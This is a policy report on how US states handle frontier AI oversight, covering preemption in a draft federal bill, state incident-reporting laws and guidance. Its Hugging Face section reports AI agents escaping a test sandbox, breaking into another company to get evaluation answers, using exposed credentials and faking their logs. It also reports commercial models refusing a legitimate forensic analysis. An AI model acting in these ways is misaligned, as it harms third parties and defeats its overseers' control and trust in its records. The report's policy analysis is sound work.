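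### How the draft compares with the older programmes

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls the arrangement "cooperative federalism" and compares it to the Clean Air Act. The draft shares some features with the older programmes, including a national standard set by a federal agency, but it has no equivalent of an approved state programme. An attorney general could opt in without showing that anyone in their office could understand an audit report, and CAISI would not review how well the office used the information it received.

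A state with little technical capacity could join easily and safely, since CAISI and the auditors would do most of the technical work. But sensitive information about dangerous models could go to as many as fifty offices with very different levels of security. The draft leaves it to the Commerce Department to set rules for sending reports securely. A basic test of each office's security, similar to the NRC's check before it signs an agreement, would be a sensible addition.

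The draft's sections on state enforcement include no grant for the attorneys general. All the new money for frontier oversight, including fees from auditors and large developers, would go to CAISI. A state could therefore have the right to sue but be unable to pay for the experts it needed. OSHA pays up to half the cost of state plans partly to avoid this problem.

The power to displace a state suit is much easier to use than OSHA's power of withdrawal. The federal government would only have to file its own case, without showing that the state had performed badly or offering it a hearing. This power could stop a poorly prepared state from losing an important case and setting a bad precedent. It could also let an administration that disliked the law protect a company by filing a case and pursuing it slowly. A time limit would help by allowing the state's suit to resume if the federal case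 made no progress within, say, six months.

One clause might also undermine the states' role. Under it, information that CAISI receives from companies as part of its general duties could not be "used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" them. Those duties include running the audit system, so a developer could argue that a state may read an audit report but not use it in court. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since so much of the draft deals with state enforcement, and a short amendment could rule it out.

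### The three-year limit

In exchange for the federal scheme, states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. They would keep their general laws and their rules on how people and businesses use AI after its release. The developers' duties, the audit system and CAISI's new legal basis would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

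The timing is a serious weakness. The ban on state laws appears to start on the day of enactment, but CAISI would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Suppose the act had become law on January 1, 2027:

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | States stop enforcing their laws on model development |
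| End of June 2027 | Deadline for CAISI's incident-reporting channel |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for developers' frameworks and first auditors |
| January 1, 2030 | The ban, the developers' duties and the audits all expire |

For up to six months, developers might have no working channel for the incident reports that California already requires. The complete federal system would then operate for about two years, long enough for perhaps four audits of each large developer. CAISI would have to write the licensing rules and approve some auditors during the first year, or developers would have no auditors to hire. It would also have to recruit specialists for an organisation guaranteed to exist for only three years.

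If Congress let everything expire in 2030, states could probably enforce their old laws again, but by then their offices might have lost the people who knew how. It would be safer for each state duty to lapse only when the federal duty replacing it was working, and for the developers' duties to continue until Congress changed them.

The sponsors see the time limit as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. This may work, but only if a future Congress agrees on a complicated law by a fixed date.

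### Supporters and critics

Supporters Obernolte and Trahan, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, credit states with serious work but say that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the draft, says a patchwork of fifty state laws would slow American companies and do little for consumers. Trahan's office says that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from becoming a single point of failure.

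Bullock makes the strongest case about capacity, arguing that the federal government has far more expertise than any state and needs to start building more now, because a serious AI emergency could arrive before the government is ready. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and in his view the state couldn't run a complex audit programme for out-of-state companies anyway. He also notes that xAI seems able to comply with California's law by publishing a very thin safety framework, whereas the Commerce Department could demand a better one under the draft.

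A recent event supports his argument that federal officials need clearer powers. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* cites the episode as an example of the uncertainty that governments and developers face without a clear law.

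Bullock nevertheless thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace too many state laws. Trahan's office says the draft would turn the three frontier laws into national standards and displace a California law on training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Bullock expects courts to find that it displaces more than that. Courts have often looked at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law did not allow.

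By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots might be invalid if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement law, and might displace many child safety laws. He worries even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass over the following three years, as models become more capable.

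More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They argued that the draft would override state laws without replacing them with a federal framework. This is a fair complaint about laws on discrimination or copyrighted training data, which the draft would replace with little or nothing, but it is wrong about frontier safety, where the draft is in several ways tougher than the state laws.

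Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She is right about model development, because a state could not require more than the federal standard. States could still add rules about how people use AI, though if Bullock is right, they would have less room to do so than it appears.

In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen criticises the draft for relying on promised federal testing and oversight frameworks that don't exist yet. He also told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules would be "just words on paper". In Flint, EPA had both a law and an emergency power and still acted late, which supports his concern. Bullock shares some of this doubt, noting that Commerce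 Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

The industry is also divided over the draft. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, says the audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. The presidents of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, rejected the draft as a giveaway to AI companies.

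### Where the proposal stands

The full draft remains a discussion document. On July 23, 2026, its sponsors introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act keeps the independent audits and incident reports and scales developers' duties to their size. Its limits on state law focus on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which seems closer to the narrow exchange that Bullock recommended.

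The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. The White House may also object to the new duties because it has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

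## Running incident response from a state office

Congress has passed none of these proposals, so mandatory reports of AI incidents go to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services receives them now, and offices in New York and Illinois will also receive them starting in January 2027.

California decided late to have its Office of Emergency Services receive AI incident reports. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have sent them to the attorney general, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Office of Emergency Services has one clear advantage, which is that its warning centre is staffed day and night. But those staff mostly deal with fires, floods and earthquakes, so someone who understands AI models still has to be on call to help them.

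At least one employee of the office has studied the subject. Michael Chen, who now works there, co-authored *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. According to the report, early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### From detection to publication

A state office can do part of every step itself. Other parts need AI specialists, or help from a developer or the federal government.

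| Step | What any state office can do | What needs technical staff | What needs outside cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Take reports from victims, employees and the public at any hour | Notice that two reports describe the same model | Developers monitor their own models |
| Deciding whether an event is reportable | Publish examples and answer developers' questions | Judge whether a model's deception raised the risk of catastrophe | The developer decides first and holds the evidence |
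| Report | Run a secure form and a telephone line | Spot missing facts | The developer files promptly and honestly |
| Assessment | Interview the developer and the victim | Read activity logs and test the model | The developer shares logs and access; CAISI lends expertise |
| Warning others | Reach local hospitals, utilities and governments | Describe what to look for without helping attackers | Federal agencies and other states spread the warning |
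| Containment | Help the people and services affected | Check that the fix works | The developer pauses the model |
| Investigation | Preserve records and alert the attorney general | Reconstruct what the model did | The developer, the victim and federal investigators share evidence |
| Publication | Publish dates, counts and response times | Explain the cause without exposing an unfixed flaw | The developer and victim check the facts |

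A state with no specialists can still run a useful reporting line. It will have the most trouble with assessment, because even an honest report can leave out what the developer failed to notice.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. Any of these events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
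- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

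An AI model that hacks a company on its own does not necessarily cause a critical safety incident. The attack counts only if it injures someone or does damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model also deceived its developer. Deception is the only part of the definition that can cover a near miss.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and sharing

The laws differ more in how quickly developers must report and where the reports can be sent next. The table is based on the texts from the California Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly, and on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

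| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Who reports | Frontier developers must; the public may | The same | The same |
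| Public records requests | Incident reports are exempt | Incident reports are exempt | Incident reports are exempt |
| Who else may receive a report | The Legislature, governor, federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | The General Assembly, governor, federal government and "appropriate State agencies" |
| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

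The event that triggers the reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. In California, the deadline starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, which could be after weeks of investigation. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. New York nearly adopted California's approach. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won the stricter version in negotiations.

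The 24-hour warning does not have to go to the state's AI office. A developer could instead call a local police department, where the duty officer might not know what to do with it. In New York the developer must still file its 72-hour report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But three days is a long time in an emergency. A state can fix much of this cheaply by giving developers one emergency number and telling police to pass on any such call at once.

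Members of the public and companies that an AI model has attacked can use the same reporting channels as developers. The offices must review developers' reports, but they don't have to review these. Employees who assess the risk of such incidents also have legal protection if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. In Illinois, they can also go to the emergency agency.

Only New York's law clearly allows its office to send a report to another state. California and Illinois can send one to CAISI, but neither law can make CAISI forward it. An office that shares a report should check the recipient's public records law, since California's exemption does not bind Nevada. The simplest fix would be for California and Illinois to add other states to their lists of recipients, provided the recipient can keep the report confidential.

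### The Hugging Face incident

California's reporting law got its first serious test from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

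The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents disrupted an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not understand the wider danger |
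| July 10–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, mostly over a weekend |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

The victim detected the intrusion days before the developer did. A law that relies on developers to report will always miss the period before the developer knows. A state office could shorten that period by collecting reports from victims and asking every frontier developer whether its models were active at the time. The office would need a list of contacts to call more than it would need engineers. A national office would do this better because the victim and the developer will often be in different states.

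When Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It said the work would usually take days. A state office should expect the same problem and, before an incident, either arrange access to such a model or agree with a developer that its staff can use a less restricted commercial model.

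OpenAI (2026) said on July 28 that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it was notifying the owners of affected services directly. This was probably the fastest way to reach them, but a state that had received no report could not check whether OpenAI had missed anyone.

### Why California's law did not require a report

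On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. The law also did not cover similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, according to Mission Local.

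Most of the definition clearly did not apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was hurt, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it did not matter that the main model was unreleased.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some of the unauthorised communication also began in training runs, before the evaluation that led to the break-in. Mission Local adds that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead whoever was watching.

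The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents cheating on a test did not make mass death or a billion-dollar loss much more likely. The state could answer that models able to break into another company while hiding their tracks had shown much of the ability needed for a catastrophic attack. Choosing between these arguments would take someone who could read the logs, and SB 53's section on incidents gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand those logs.

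State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

A shorter deadline alone would have changed little. If the break-in had been reportable and the reporting period had started on July 20, a 72-hour report would have been due on July 23 and a 15-day report on August 4. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before either date.

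Requiring reports of near misses could have helped much more. Suppose developers had to report agents reaching the internet without permission, and the deadline ran from July 5, when OpenAI opened its security incident. A 72-hour report would have been due on July 8, two days before the break-in began, but a 15-day report would not have been due until July 20, after the break-in was over. Even the earlier report would have depended on OpenAI's leaders understanding what was happening, which they did not.

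### Attempts to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in and applies even if no one is hurt. But the request, as reported, mainly covered monitoring and security, so legislators would still have to write a matching duty to report such incidents to the state.

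On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Disclosure would go further than a confidential report to an emergency office and would let other possible victims check their own systems.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said wider rules could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising those competitors' costs. He accepted that the protections might still be necessary. His concern would be serious if California extended the rules to ordinary start-ups, but SB 53 requires reports only from companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

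The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The incident definition appears unchanged. Newsom instead ordered state agencies on September 18 to develop new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

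The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, require developers to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Legislature would have to act on these proposals. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also confirms that Newsom signed SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, and a second law creating a state registry of AI auditors.

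A shutdown power would fill the largest gap in California's response, since the emergency office can currently only pass a report to someone else. It would also make a mistake much more harmful. Shutting down a widely used model could interrupt work in hospitals and businesses across the country, so the state would need specialists who could judge within hours whether the danger justified a shutdown.

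A federal bill introduced in the same month as the break-in probably would not have covered it either. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report loss of control, deception, and incidents with at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. But the duty would not apply during "red-teaming or other structured testing", an exclusion much broader than California's.

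### The same event under four sets of rules

New York and Illinois use California's definition, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not be reportable there even after their laws take effect. The draft Great American AI Act might well cover it, because its definition doesn't require actual harm. In that case OpenAI would have had until August 4 to tell CAISI.

All three state laws would apply if the agents had broken into a hospital, a patient had been injured as a result, and other patients were still in danger. In this scenario, the developer makes the connection at 9 a.m. on Monday, July 20. The table assumes that all four sets of rules are in force and compares two states with the same legal powers.

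| Time | What the rules require | State with a specialist team | State without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. (hour 0) | The clocks start | Knows nothing yet, unless the hospital has called | The same |
| By Tuesday, 9 a.m. (hour 24) | All four: the developer warns an authority of the imminent danger | A specialist calls the developer to ask whether the model has stopped and what else it reached | The duty officer calls the hospital, helps it move patients and asks CAISI for a specialist |
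| Tuesday to Thursday (hours 24–72) | No further deadline | Compares the developer's account with the hospital's logs and tells other hospitals what to look for | Forwards the developer's own warning, without being able to check it |
| By Thursday, 9 a.m. (hour 72) | New York and Illinois: written report due | Asks about gaps between the report and the logs | Checks that the form is complete and sends it to CAISI |
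| By August 4 (day 15) | California and the federal draft: written report due | Has its own account of the cause | Has the developer's account, plus anything CAISI has provided |

Both states can do most of the urgent physical work on the first day, because moving patients does not require an AI specialist. The difference in technical capacity starts to matter on the second day, when someone has to decide whether the danger is over. A state that can afford only a little outside help should therefore buy a contract that puts a specialist on the phone within 24 hours, before it pays for a laboratory.

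A state without its own response team depends on help from CAISI, which no law requires CAISI to give. It would also struggle to warn small hospitals and towns, many of which have left the shared cybersecurity centre that once distributed such alerts. Under the federal draft, incident reports would go to CAISI and to attorneys general who had opted in, so each attorney general would need a standing arrangement to alert the state's emergency managers.

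### Duplicate reports

From January 2027, a developer covered by all three laws will have to report the same incident to four offices: one in California, one in New York and two in Illinois. If every other state copied California, the total would rise to 51. At half an hour per report, that would be more than 25 hours of work, some of it done by people who should be containing the incident.

Cybersecurity shows how such duties accumulate. In a September 2023 report to Congress, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents at 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. The rules differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting deadline began to run and what the report had to contain. The department recommended a model definition, a model deadline and a common form, and suggested looking into a single reporting portal.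 The count excluded state data breach laws, which every state has.

The AI laws are much easier to combine, at least for now. All three states' forms must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. One form, sent to all four offices within 72 hours, could therefore satisfy every state. The offices could agree on this without new legislation.

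New York and Illinois, like California, can accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is roughly as strict or stricter. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline would have trouble meeting this test in New York and Illinois. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include independent audits. New York requires developers that use this route to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. The California text reproduced by CounselStack has no such requirement, and neither does the Illinois law. If either state accepted a federal rule, its office might learn of incidents only if the federal government chose to share them.

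Duplicate reports can also distort the statistics. Each state will publish anonymous totals, so if three states each report one incident, readers will not know whether there were three incidents or one. The offices should give each incident a shared number and publish how many of their cases also appear in another state's total.

### California's first annual report

The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature its first summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The information must be anonymous and combined across incidents, and CalMatters points out that readers therefore will not learn which models were involved. If there was only one incident, the office may be able to publish very little without revealing the company.

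The total could easily be zero, since the best-known AI incident of the year did not have to be reported. A zero would be hard to interpret because it could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that the threshold is too high or that companies are breaking the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

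A few extra figures would make the report much more informative:

- how many reports came from developers and how many from the public
- how many described events below the legal threshold
- how long developers took to report after discovering an incident
- how long each report waited before a specialist read it
- how many reports the office passed to the federal government

SB 53 doesn't require this breakdown but appears to allow it, provided the figures reveal no trade secrets or security risks. The waiting times would be especially useful. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the state report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

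New York and Illinois also require their offices to recommend any changes they think the law needs. California gives that job to its Department of Technology, whose first recommendations on the law's definitions are due the same day as the incident report. A California State Assembly analysis describes the department's task as advising on which companies the law should cover. Legislators who want to know whether the incident threshold is too high may therefore have to ask the emergency office.

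## Issuing guidance, and what local trust adds

Most schools, clinics and employers will never file a critical safety incident report, so guidance is the main way a state can influence how they use AI. States already have some practice at this, since by 2025 every state had adopted or started work on policies on AI in public administration, according to Dedyaev. A state can adopt a national body's guidance, adapt another state's or write its own.

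### Adopting a national text

The usual national text is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The framework is voluntary and sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A clinic buying software that summarises patient visits might apply them like this:

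- Govern: name a doctor who is responsible for the software.
- Map: work out what could happen if a summary left out an allergy.
- Measure: compare a sample of summaries with recordings of the visits.
- Manage: fix the problems or stop using the software.

The framework covers every industry and sets no pass mark, so the clinic would still have to decide how many errors are too many. A state can help by answering questions like that for its own institutions.

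Washington State did something similar for its employees in August 2023. Its interim guidelines on generative AI used principles from NIST, such as reliability, safety and privacy, and added one about serving a public purpose. They also included practical instructions, such as to check facts, disclose the use of AI and keep confidential information out of public chatbots. Writing those instructions took more knowledge of office work than of machine learning.

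Texas gives NIST's work some legal force. Under its 2025 AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review may have a defence if it substantially follows the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI. A state that refers to the latest version doesn't have to update its law each time NIST makes a revision, but it accepts changes it may not want. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

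### Adapting another state's text or writing a new one

In April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general published an advisory explaining how the state's existing consumer protection, data security and discrimination laws apply to AI. Oregon's Department of Justice published one in the same format that December. Oregon's version cites its own statutes and also discusses the state's consumer privacy act, including when a company needs consent to train a model on personal data. These differences show what a state borrowing another's advisory would need to change, though the resemblance doesn't prove that Oregon's lawyers worked from the Massachusetts document. Insurance regulators avoid much of this rewriting by sharing a model AI bulletin.

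Utah's AI office and professional licensing division published their own guidance for mental health therapists in April 2025. It covers topics including patient consent, privacy and whether a tool suits a particular patient. The AI office had already studied mental health chatbots and negotiated with ElizaChat, a company developing one for teenagers, so it had seen some of the problems before advising therapists.

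| | Adopt a national text | Adapt another state's | Write a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Washington State, from NIST | Oregon, in the same format as Massachusetts | Utah, for therapists |
| What the state adds | Instructions for its own employees | Its own statutes | Nearly everything |
| Who has to do it | An official who knows the workplace | A lawyer | AI specialists, lawyers and people from the profession |
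| Main danger | Advice too general to use | Another state's mistakes or legal assumptions | Missing risks that the writers don't know about |

A state with little technical capacity can manage the first two routes, and combining them is probably best. It could take the technical advice from NIST and the plain wording from another state, then ask a lawyer to replace the legal references. Testing the draft with two or three schools or clinics would show where people misunderstand it. The state should also give readers someone to call and set a date for revising the text, since advice about chatbots can become outdated within months.

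The third route is risky even for a state with an active AI committee. Migineishvili and colleagues compared 18 state committee reports with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents. None of the state reports discussed the danger of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, while 48% of the research documents did. Only 13% of the state reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. A state can safely omit most of these risks from a guide for primary schools, but not from one for water utilities.

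### Trust by level of government

A common argument for issuing guidance in a state's name is that people trust state and local government more than the federal government. The argument assumes that this trust makes people more willing to report problems and follow advice, so oversight should work better when states run it. Each step of the argument could be wrong independently of the others.

General polling supports the claim about trust. In September 2026, 67% of Americans trusted their local government and 55% their state government, according to Gallup figures in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026). *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) found that trust in the federal government to handle domestic problems had fallen to a record low. That means it was no higher than the 38% Gallup had measured a year earlier, so states lead by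 at least 17 points. *Americans rate their federal, state and local governments less positively* (Pew Research Center, 2024) also found that Americans viewed their state and local governments much more positively than the federal government.

The lead differs greatly by party. The figures below, for September 2025, come from Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*.

| Share with a great deal or fair amount of trust | Democrats | Republicans |
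|---|---|---|
| Local government | 79% | 61% |
| State government | 68% | 62% |
| Federal executive branch | 4% | 92% |

With a Republican president in office, Republicans trusted the federal executive far more than their own states. Much of that 92% is presumably support for the president rather than for federal agencies. In the Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks*, which used a different question, the share of Republicans with high trust in the federal government peaked at 34% in 2025 and 2026. But trust in the federal government clearly depends on who runs it, and a 2026 Marquette University poll also found sharp shifts when the White House changes hands.

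General trust is also an imperfect guide to trust in a particular service. *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*, a May 2026 survey by States United, found that state and local officials were the most trusted to run elections. But in public health, an early 2021 poll by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Harvard's school of public health found that more adults had a great deal of trust in the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (52%) than in local (44%) or state (41%) health departments.

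A federal agency's technical reputation can therefore outweigh the general preference for local government, but that reputation may not last. The share of adults with high trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% in 2024 to 16% in 2026, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. A state that relies on CAISI's advice should probably issue the guidance under its own name and credit CAISI in the technical notes.

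### Who the public wants to regulate AI

People can trust their state government in general without wanting it to lead on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 15% of 1,330 adults chose the states when asked to choose between federal and state leadership. Polls by Fox News and by the AI Policy Institute, a group that works on AI regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026), offered different choices and got different answers.

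| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Should the federal government or the states lead? | Federal 52%, states 15%, unsure 33% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Tech industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
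| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | What should states be allowed to do? | Regulate until Congress acts 50%, regulate indefinitely 20%, nothing 16% |

Most people seem to want federal leadership but don't want states to stop work while they wait for it. Support for the states differs little by party. In the Annenberg survey, 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans chose state leadership, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose federal leadership. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI.

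The Annenberg figures deserve the most weight on who should lead, because the survey used a probability-based panel and a simple question. The AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels, and both it and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, have positions in the debate. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate, but another question used leading wording, describing preemption as forcing states "to sit on the sidelines".

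Confidence in federal regulation of AI is weak. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans by February 2026. People can evidently want the federal government to lead while doubting that it will do the job well.

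### Trust and compliance

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the most evidence on whether trust makes people follow official advice. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov (2020) compared movement in European regions before and after lockdowns. People cut non-essential trips by more in regions where trust in politicians had been higher before the pandemic. A successful lockdown therefore can't have created that trust, although high-trust regions may have differed in other ways.

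A 2022 study in *The Lancet* estimated the correlation between trust and infection rates across 177 countries. If trust caused the differences in infection rates, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every less trusting country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, with a plausible range of 6% to 18%. The same calculation for trust between people gave about 40%, but a state AI office can do very little to increase that kind of trust. Even the 13% reduction would have required a large increase in trust in government.

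Guy Grossman and colleagues (2020) used mobile phone data from about 3,100 US counties in March 2020. They found that movement fell by about as much when governors recommended staying at home as when they ordered it. Voluntary guidance from a state can therefore change behaviour in an emergency.

However, the study found that Democratic-leaning counties responded more strongly to Republican governors than to Democratic ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust. Perhaps these counties found unexpected advice more convincing. The study also didn't test whether the same advice would have worked less well coming from a federal official, the comparison that the argument for devolution needs.

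These findings probably apply best to teachers, patients and employees deciding whether to follow advice about AI. They may still overstate the effect, because people who stayed at home were protecting themselves from a disease they feared. A clinic that reports a faulty AI tool, by contrast, mostly protects other clinics and may attract an investigation.

### Whether companies respond to trust

Companies have lawyers, competitors and penalties to consider, so public opinion polls are a poor guide to their behaviour. The most relevant evidence concerns how regulators treat them. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied nursing home inspections in Australia in the 1990s and found that compliance later improved in homes whose managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. State inspectors could build that kind of relationship with local clinics, but so could a federal inspector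 who visited regularly.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The next year NASA, which had no power over pilots' licences, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removed names from them, and the FAA agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly. The system has since received more than two million reports.

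Pilots were willing to trust another national agency that had no power to punish them, so an agency's separation from the enforcer mattered more than whether it was local. Illinois lacks that separation, because AI developers must send incident reports to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency. The state could keep that rule for serious incidents and let a university collect confidential reports of near misses from clinics and schools. Large developers would probably still report mainly because the law requires it.

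### Whether more compliance means better oversight

Even if more people follow a state's advice, it may prevent fewer mistakes if the advice is worse. Suppose a national guide would prevent 100 harmful mistakes if everyone followed it, and a weaker state guide would prevent 80. If 50% of people follow the national guide and 60% follow the state's, the national guide prevents 50 mistakes and the state guide prevents 48.

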